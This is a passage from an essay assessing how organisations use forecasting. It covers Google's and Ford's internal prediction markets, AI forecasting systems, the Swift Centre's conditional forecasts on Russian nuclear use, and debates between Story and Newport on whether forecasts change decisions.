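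In their data, members of a project's team and their friends made about 10% of the trades on that project. They tended to be optimistic and made no consistent profit. Long-serving software engineers at headquarters were less optimistic and more profitable. An employer who wants a forecast of a project should therefore ask people who understand the work but aren't on the team.

The market changed what managers did at least twice. For six quarters in a row, Google had missed its goal of hiring a senior executive, and traders had given the goal very poor odds. An executive joked to the whole company about the "lack of brown-nosing" and announced changes to the plans for the post, and Google filled it the next quarter. In ITBusiness.ca's *Google searches for way to improve business decisions*, Cowgill described a manager who saw that traders expected a project to be late, investigated and found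 faults.

Successes like these make forecasts harder to score. Suppose a market gives a project a 20% chance of finishing on time, the manager sees the price and fixes the problem, and the project finishes on time. The forecast gets a poor Brier score of (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64, and the traders who bet on a delay lose their stakes. Next time they may allow for the manager's reaction and keep the price higher, which weakens the warning. A company that judges its market only by accuracy could close it even though it helps managers fix problems.

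Google abandoned the first market in 2011. According to a summary of Schwarz's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* (2024), the team had hoped to offer it to the public, but American gambling law prevented this, which is not one of Story's reasons. Schwarz started a second internal market, Gleangen, in 2020. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reported that within about a year, more than 10,000 employees had made over 175,000 predictions. That is 100 times as many participants as Story thinks a very large company needs. But Schwarz found it hard to turn the predictions into something decision makers could act on, so high participation did not solve the problem that matters most to Story.

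### Small trials and threatened managers

In its 2021 review of company markets, Samotsvety gave nearly the same advice as Story but was less sure of the cause. The group thought academics had overstated the benefits, and it also listed poor software as a likely cause. The three cases justify that caution, because no single explanation covers them all. The American market had no owner, the first Google market had trouble with gambling law, and the British tournament continued.

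One reply to Samotsvety and Story is that an organization can run a much smaller market than one open to all its staff. Ford admitted only employees in marketing, engineering and vehicle design to its market, and asked them to forecast weekly sales of six models for 13 weeks. Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that the market's mean squared error was 25% lower than that of the company's own sales forecaster, so its typical error was about 13% smaller. This evidence is only suggestive, because if the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in ten.

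Ford uses sales forecasts to decide how many parts to order and cars to build, so any gain in accuracy was on something that mattered to the company. Story's question about value for money still applies, because Ford already employed a forecaster and would have to save enough on parts and unsold cars to cover the added cost of the market. Cowgill and Zitzewitz also studied Koch Industries, an industrial conglomerate, where a main aim was to help senior managers become better calibrated. This fits Story's view that such systems are most useful to an organization for learning about its people.

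The other reply is that markets fail because accurate prices can threaten managers. A price that shows the company a project is in trouble can harm the project's manager, who may also have a say in whether the market continues. In a forum thread that the user mfro opened about Schwarz's article, *The death and life of prediction markets at Google*, Schwarz quoted its conclusion that forecasting a company's own progress means dealing with "the moral mazes that managers face". Questions about competitors cause almost none of this trouble. Another participant warned that employees who have bet on a delay might work slowly to cause one. Schwarz responded to a more general worry, that people with a stake will try to alter outcomes, by writing that stakes can be low and that researchers who have studied company markets found no evidence of manipulation.

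This explanation fits the interviewees who thought American officials feared a record of their errors. It also fits Google's experience better than Story's first reason does, because Google asked about its most important goals and still had trouble getting managers to use the answers. But Schwarz, who has built such a market, has an interest in blaming something other than the product, just as Story has an interest in blaming the product. To test the two explanations, a company could ask forecasting questions about its own deadlines and about its competitors, then record which forecasts managers used. If they used only the forecasts about competitors, fear of exposure would be the better explanation. If they used neither set, Story would look right.

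Samotsvety would allow markets on outside economic questions, which are also politically safe. But these are the questions on which employees have the least private knowledge and an AI system has the best chance of replacing them.

### What AI forecasters change

From January to April 2026, Metaculus ran a tournament in which 173 AI forecasting programs answered 297 scored questions. It compared the programs with professional human forecasters, who finished narrowly ahead.

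An organization that accepts slightly lower accuracy can save a lot of money. FutureSearch's system cost $8 a question in mid-2026. At that price, a company could update 50 forecasts every week for a year for $20,800, compared with Story's minimum of six figures for an internal contest. It would not need prizes or a project lead to keep people enthusiastic, and a firm of 500 would pay the same as a firm of 100,000. Story's objections about expense and participation are now much weaker for questions that public information can answer.

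AI also reduces the work of writing questions. Researchers used AI agents to write 1,499 varied forecasting questions and determine the outcomes several months later. They estimated that about 96% of the questions were clear and checkable and that the agents resolved about 95% of them correctly. More capable models also forecast better on these questions. Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134, which was 25% lower than the 0.179 of the smaller and older Gemini 2.5 Flash. Getting one outcome in 20 wrong would annoy people competing for a prize, but it matters much less when forecasters aren't being ranked.

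A clear question can still be irrelevant to the decision. An AI system can produce 100 checkable questions about North Korea in minutes, but it can't pick out the ones that matter unless someone tells it whether the minister is considering sanctions, talks or a naval deployment. It could help a company with unexpected dangers by watching hundreds of risks that no committee would have time to discuss. Somebody would then have to decide which probabilities deserve attention, and that also requires knowing what the decision is.

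Employees' private knowledge is also hard to replace. An employer can give an AI system access to internal documents, but people often leave bad news out of them. An anonymous survey or small prediction market among staff still has an advantage for this kind of information, provided managers will tolerate the answers.

The American market also suggests that low cost will not be enough. Analysts could look up its forecasts for free, but over ten years hardly any of them put one in a report.

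## Producing forecasts that decision makers can use

In January 2022, Story tweeted that it was hard to find a forecast that had changed anyone's course. Story had blamed the audience in the previous tweet, writing that most people with a stake in forecasting were more interested in comparing forecasters and methods than in reading the forecasts. In the 2023 interview with Telling the Future, Story put more of the responsibility on forecasters, saying they were "firing these forecasts out into the void" instead of finding out what decision makers needed.

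### From the decision to the briefing

Story's alternative starts with forecasters finding out the decision maker's options. For the minister worried about North Korea, these might be new sanctions, an offer of talks or a naval deployment. The forecasters then settle on one broad topic, such as the risk of a military clash this year, and the panel breaks it into smaller questions. In a tournament, the organizer usually writes the questions, but here a forecaster who thinks the real danger is a quarrel between North Korea and China can add a question about it. This leaves some room for the unexpected warnings Story values.

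Next, the panel makes conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event if another happens. It might put the chance of a missile test within 60 days at 50% if the minister sends ships and 30% otherwise. The forecasters also write down their reasons, and the numbers and comments go into a briefing. Story says the aim is to get as close as possible to "well calibrated forecasters explain how they see it".

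The briefing has to be worth more to the client than it costs, so Story thinks working cheaply is very important. If fifteen forecasters each spend ten hours on a topic at $100 an hour, their time costs $15,000. A 15% chance of preventing a $100,000 mistake would be worth just enough to cover that cost.

Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, recommends the same starting point. At a June 2026 conference, he said researchers often begin with the academic literature but should begin with questions policymakers care about (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026).

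Forecasters who work closely with a minister may also learn which answer the minister wants and lean towards it, a risk that Story doesn't discuss. Anonymous entries and public scores help protect a tournament from this. A panel can get part of the same protection if its members write down their forecasts separately before discussing them.

### The October 2022 forecasts on nuclear weapons

Story's essay uses the Swift Centre's forecasts about Russia and nuclear weapons as its example. The Centre published them for general readers, so they illustrate every step except finding out what options a particular decision maker has.

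UnHerd (2022), a British online magazine, published the first round of forecasts on 17 October. The panel's median forecast was a 9% chance that somebody would detonate a nuclear weapon in Europe as a hostile act before 30 April 2023, with individual forecasts ranging from about 5% to 20%. Spread evenly over the period, the 9% comes to about 1.3% in any 30 days. The panel also estimated the risk in the 30 days after possible Ukrainian advances. It gave 5.1% if Ukraine recaptured Melitopol, a city in the south-east, 1.6% if it recaptured Mariupol, which lay deep behind Russian lines, and 1.2% if it expelled Russia completely from the Donetsk and Luhansk regions.

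The forecasters explained this pattern in their written comments. Most thought that if Russia were going to use a nuclear weapon, it would do so before losing Mariupol. One thought that if Russia were driven out of Donetsk and Luhansk, it would already have lost the war and would have no reason to use a nuclear weapon. The panel therefore saw more danger partway through a Russian retreat than at the end, which a reader could not have learned from the 9% alone.

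By the end of October, the panel had cut its forecast for the same deadline to about 4%, because Russia had shown that it was committed to fighting with conventional weapons. An official who had planned around the 9% would have needed a new briefing within three weeks. In this second round, the Swift Centre's *The consequences of Russia using a nuclear weapon*, the forecasters suggested what might follow a detonation, and the Centre refined their ideas into 14 questions. These are six of the answers:

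| Event within 90 days | After a detonation | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Forces of a NATO country enter Ukraine or its airspace to fight | 58% | 0.6% |
| Blockade of Kaliningrad, Russia's Baltic outpost | 44% | Almost zero |
| Putin leaves office | 44% | 4.2% |
| US names Russia a state sponsor of terrorism | 40% | 4% |
| American nuclear strike on Russia | 11% | Close to zero |
| US–Russian nuclear war that kills at least a million people | 5% | Under 0.1% |

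An official could use these figures to decide what to prepare for first. The panel thought NATO forces were about five times as likely to enter Ukraine as the United States was to reply with a nuclear weapon. A finance ministry would have been more interested in the panel's forecast that a detonation would lower American GDP in 2023 by about 10%.

The forecasts can also be multiplied. The panel put the chance of a detonation at 4.3% to one decimal place, and the chance of a large nuclear war after one at 5%:

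0.043 × 0.05 = 0.00215, or about 0.2%

That is roughly one chance in 465, and it covers only a war that follows an earlier Russian detonation. The panel also put the chance of such a war starting without an earlier detonation at up to 0.1% in any 90 days, which could nearly double the total over six months.

Even a 0.2% risk of at least a million deaths represents an expected loss of more than 2,000 lives. A government could reduce that expected loss by at least 500 lives by cutting the chance of a detonation from 4.3% to 3.3%, or by cutting the chance of war after a detonation from 5% to about 3.8%. An official can therefore compare a policy that deters Russia with one that restrains the Western response.

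The forecasting group Samotsvety (2022) used its own nuclear forecasts that month to address a single choice, whether to leave London. It guessed that its readers would lose between 2 and 300 hours of life, on average, by staying for the next one to three months, and recommended leaving if Russia used a tactical nuclear weapon in Ukraine. The range is very wide, but readers knew what to watch for and what to do. The Swift Centre described the consequences of a detonation in much more detail but didn't recommend any action.

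### What the disagreement tells a reader

The group put the chance of NATO entry at 58%, but one forecaster said 90% and another said 1%. Their written comments suggest some reasons for the disagreement. Western officials had threatened military action, but they might only have been trying to deter Russia. Some forecasters also expected close allies of Ukraine, such as Poland, to act even if Hungary or Turkey obstructed a joint mission.

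A minister who sees a gap like this should ask the two forecasters to explain their reasoning. If they disagree about American intentions, the minister can ask Washington. If one counts a single air strike as "entering" and the other expects ground troops, they disagree only about the wording, and a clearer question will resolve the disagreement.

The highest and lowest forecasts don't show what everyone else thought. UnHerd's *Will Putin use WMDs* (2022) had a panel of fifteen. In a group of that size, two people could produce a range of 1% to 90% while the other thirteen all said 60%. A briefing should therefore show every forecast, without names if necessary.

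The combined risk is also uncertain, because forecasts of a large nuclear war after a detonation ran from 0.25% to 10%. If the chance of a detonation stays at 4.3%, the combined risk could be from about 0.01% to 0.43%, so "about 0.2%" makes the panel seem much more certain than it was.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes three workshops in which disagreement was one of the main subjects. The organizers asked specialists and skilled forecasters to estimate the chance of escalation in specific hypothetical situations that policymakers might face. They wanted to know, among other things, whether the estimates could help identify why people disagreed, so that they could try to resolve it.

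### Forecasts that nobody can score

Nobody detonated a nuclear weapon in Europe before 30 April 2023, so nobody can score the panel's forecasts of what would follow a detonation. A panel that had put NATO entry at 5% instead of 58% would have the same record. The forecasts for a world without a detonation can be scored, but they were much easier to make. In his essay, Story hopes to keep the "precision and accountability" of tournaments, but conditional forecasts about rare disasters provide little accountability.

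The client then has to rely on how the forecasters did on other questions. The first October round offers a small test because it included six questions about territory that Ukraine might regain by 1 April 2023:

| Place | Panel's forecast that Ukraine would regain it |
|---|---|
| Sievierodonetsk | 71% |
| Melitopol | 48% |
| Chaplynka | 44% |
| All of Kherson and Zaporizhia regions | 31% |
| Mariupol | 21% |
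| All of Donetsk and Luhansk regions | 18% |

Ukraine regained none of them by the deadline, though the panel's probabilities implied that it would regain two or three. The average Brier score was 0.18, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. All six answers depended on the same military campaign, so this is closer to one disappointing forecast than to six. It is weak evidence about the general skill of the panel, which included superforecasters from the Good Judgment Project.

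Research on forecasting tournaments supports the Swift Centre's choice of forecasters more than its briefings. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a review of more than 100 books and articles, found strong evidence that selecting and training forecasters improves accuracy. It found little evidence for foresight exercises, in which people look for early signs of change and work through possible futures, partly because people in the field have shown little interest in testing them. A panel that writes its own questions about the aftermath of a nuclear attack combines elements of forecasting and foresight.

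A client can make the panel more accountable by asking for some forecasts that can be checked within a few months. But strict wording then causes the same problem as in a tournament. For the Swift Centre's *UK Ransomware forecasts*, published in 2025, the panel estimated the chance that an AI model would score at least 30% on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, by that August. One forecaster gave a 95% chance that developers would build a good enough model, but only 45% on the question as written because the test's public leaderboard was seldom updated.

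The same forecasts show that a condition can be useful even when it barely changes the estimate. The panel expected victims to report 341 ransomware attacks to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that year, and 353 if a model passed the Cybench threshold. The forecasters thought too little of the year was left for better AI to matter. An official who had planned to use that threshold as a warning sign could have looked for a better sign.

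### Why a conditional forecast may not show cause

The panel gave Putin a 44% chance of leaving office within 90 days of a nuclear detonation and a 4.2% chance without one. The forecasters pointed out that a leader who uses a nuclear weapon may already be losing the war badly enough to be in danger at home, so the difference doesn't mean that using the weapon would itself make his removal ten times as likely.

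An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose there are 1,000 possible versions of the next few months. In 100 of them the Russian army collapses, and Putin uses a nuclear weapon in 30 of those. In the other 900 the army holds, and he uses a nuclear weapon in 9 of those. Suppose also that he loses office in half of the versions with a collapse and 2% of the others, whether or not he has used the weapon. He then loses office in about 39% of the 39 versions with a detonation and about 5.5% of the 961 without one. The gap is nearly as wide as the panel's, although in this example the detonation has no effect on his survival in office.

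The real forecasters thought a detonation would itself add to the danger. One thought even ordinary people might try to overthrow Putin. But the two percentages don't show how much of the difference comes from the detonation and how much from the war going badly.

FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* gives a more extreme case. The company asked the AI model Claude Opus 5 for the chance that an AI-caused event would do more than $1 billion in damage. The model estimated about 62% if the US legislated a pause in training the most advanced AI by the end of 2026, and 8% if it did not. It gave the legislation only a 1.5% chance. It reasoned that Congress would probably pass a pause only after a severe shock, not that the pause itself would cause a disaster.

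Whether this matters depends on the decision. An official preparing for the aftermath of a detonation needs to know what else is likely to be true by then, including whether Putin will still be in power, and can use the 44% as it stands. An official deciding whether to help Ukraine retake Melitopol can't treat the rise from 1.3% to 5.1% as the added risk from that help. Ukraine might take the city because the Russian army had already collapsed.

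For choices like that, the forecasters should condition on the decision itself, predicting what happens if the minister approves the weapons on Monday and what happens if the minister refuses. FutureSearch thinks such forecasts can reflect the decision's effects when a specific person is deciding, has given the forecasters the background, will decide soon and can't easily reverse the choice. It sells these forecasts and says its approach rests on experience rather than theory. The first two conditions support Story's advice to work closely with the decision maker, because an outside panel seldom knows exactly who is choosing or what they already know.

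### Newport's account of British government

James Newport, the Swift Centre's executive director, previously worked at the Treasury, where he led a team on the economic response to the war in Ukraine. In his April 2026 essay *Why Forecasting Fails Decision Makers*, he agrees with Story that forecasters answer questions nobody in government has asked. People who had built AI forecasting tools told him that their users wanted help finding the right questions more than they wanted probabilities.

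Newport says more than Story about what happens to a forecast inside a department. Advice to a minister has to get past senior officials and the minister's private office. If it contains a raw percentage, they will probably send it back as too technical. Even if the number reaches the minister, it may not help. Newport recalls ministers who couldn't read a graph properly. Newport's account partly supports the explanation Story called self-serving, which is that officials resist probabilities. But Newport still blames forecasters, because they refuse to learn how departments work.

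Newport also cares less about accuracy than Story, who wants forecasters with proven records to explain their views. Newport thinks a decision maker gains little from a forecaster who is 2% more accurate than another, and gains most from discovering that two colleagues' estimates are 40 percentage points apart. Without numbers, they might never notice they disagree. At the Harvard conference, Tetlock said that experts' phrases such as "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from 20% to 80%.

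But a 40-point gap is informative only if both people are answering the same question. If one official takes "escalation" to mean a missile test and another takes it to mean an invasion, they may not disagree. The careful definitions that Newport criticizes forecasters for debating let people find out whether they do. A department could reasonably spend an hour on definitions instead of weeks.

Newport and Story also seem to differ on what counts as success. In 2022, Story looked for a change of course that benefited the user. Newport considers it a victory if officials reach the same final advice through clearer reasoning and uncover hidden risks. That is sensible, since a good review will sometimes confirm the original plan. But it also makes failure hard to detect, because almost anyone who runs a workshop can claim that it improved the reasoning.

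Story and Newport also weigh money differently. Story treats a customer's willingness to pay as the test of a useful forecast. Newport complains that funders gave tens of millions of dollars to platforms and research, even after the British and American governments had closed their own platforms, while practical work struggled. He had interested the Bank of England and the team that trains 50,000 British policy officials, but couldn't find money for the workshops or for the six months it would take to get through procurement. By Story's test, it is a bad sign that neither body paid, but Newport's experience suggests the reason may only be that public bodies are slow to buy things.

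*Bridging the Gap on AI Safety Policy* (2026), which Newport posted a few days later, describes an attempt to put forecasts into a form officials can use. The Swift Centre supplied forecasts for five AI scenarios and a four-page template like those used to advise political leaders. Participants sent in 29 briefs, each with options and a recommendation for a specific type of leader. Newport had in mind an official with 15 minutes to read and 48 hours to make a recommendation.

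In the competition, participants chose policy options after the panel had made its forecasts, which is the reverse of Story's order. Newport writes that policy advice needs two predictions: what will happen, and how an intervention would change it. The panel had supplied only the first, so the participants had to predict the effects of each intervention.

### Whether a Swift Centre forecast has changed a decision

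The Swift Centre's *Client Case Studies* describes three projects. Google DeepMind asked the Centre's panel how future AI systems would perform on its tests of dangerous or important capabilities, and used the forecasts in a published paper. Metrea, an aerospace company, combined its own experts with Swift forecasters to estimate risks to its business in a volatile region. Open Nuclear Network brought specialists to a workshop that the Centre ran.

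According to the Centre, its report allowed Metrea to plan "with greater confidence", and the workshop's estimates "informed" later responses to risk. The Centre doesn't name anything either client did differently. Christian Holland of Metrea praised the forecasters for working out what the probabilities would mean for the business, as Story says forecasters should. Holland expected the results to be useful in future decisions but didn't describe any. The Centre chose these examples and testimonials to advertise its services.

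In a reply to *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, Newport added that the Centre had worked with leading AI companies and was advising a British minister's team on a central part of its policy. He couldn't give details of the work with the companies. The head of the Forecasting Research Institute also wrote that much of the field's influence on decisions isn't public. Both explanations are believable, but a prospective client has no way to check them.

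The institute's head did give one public example. Coefficient Giving, a large charitable funder, invited proposals for better AI tests partly because forecasters in a tournament had predicted that models would soon reach the top scores on most existing ones. The best-documented changes at Google and in the British government also followed forecasts from internal systems of the kind Story advises against. Those systems ran for years and involved thousands of people, so they had many more chances to produce a good example than a small consultancy with confidential clients.

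Even under the heading "Talking my own book", Story is tentative, writing that there "may be a way" to combine the strengths of tournaments and private briefings and that the Swift Centre is exploring it.

A client can collect better evidence with little effort. Before each briefing, the decision makers write down what they plan to do and what would change their minds. Afterwards, they record what they chose and why. If several briefings haven't changed their plans, they can ask whether the discussions were still worth the fee.
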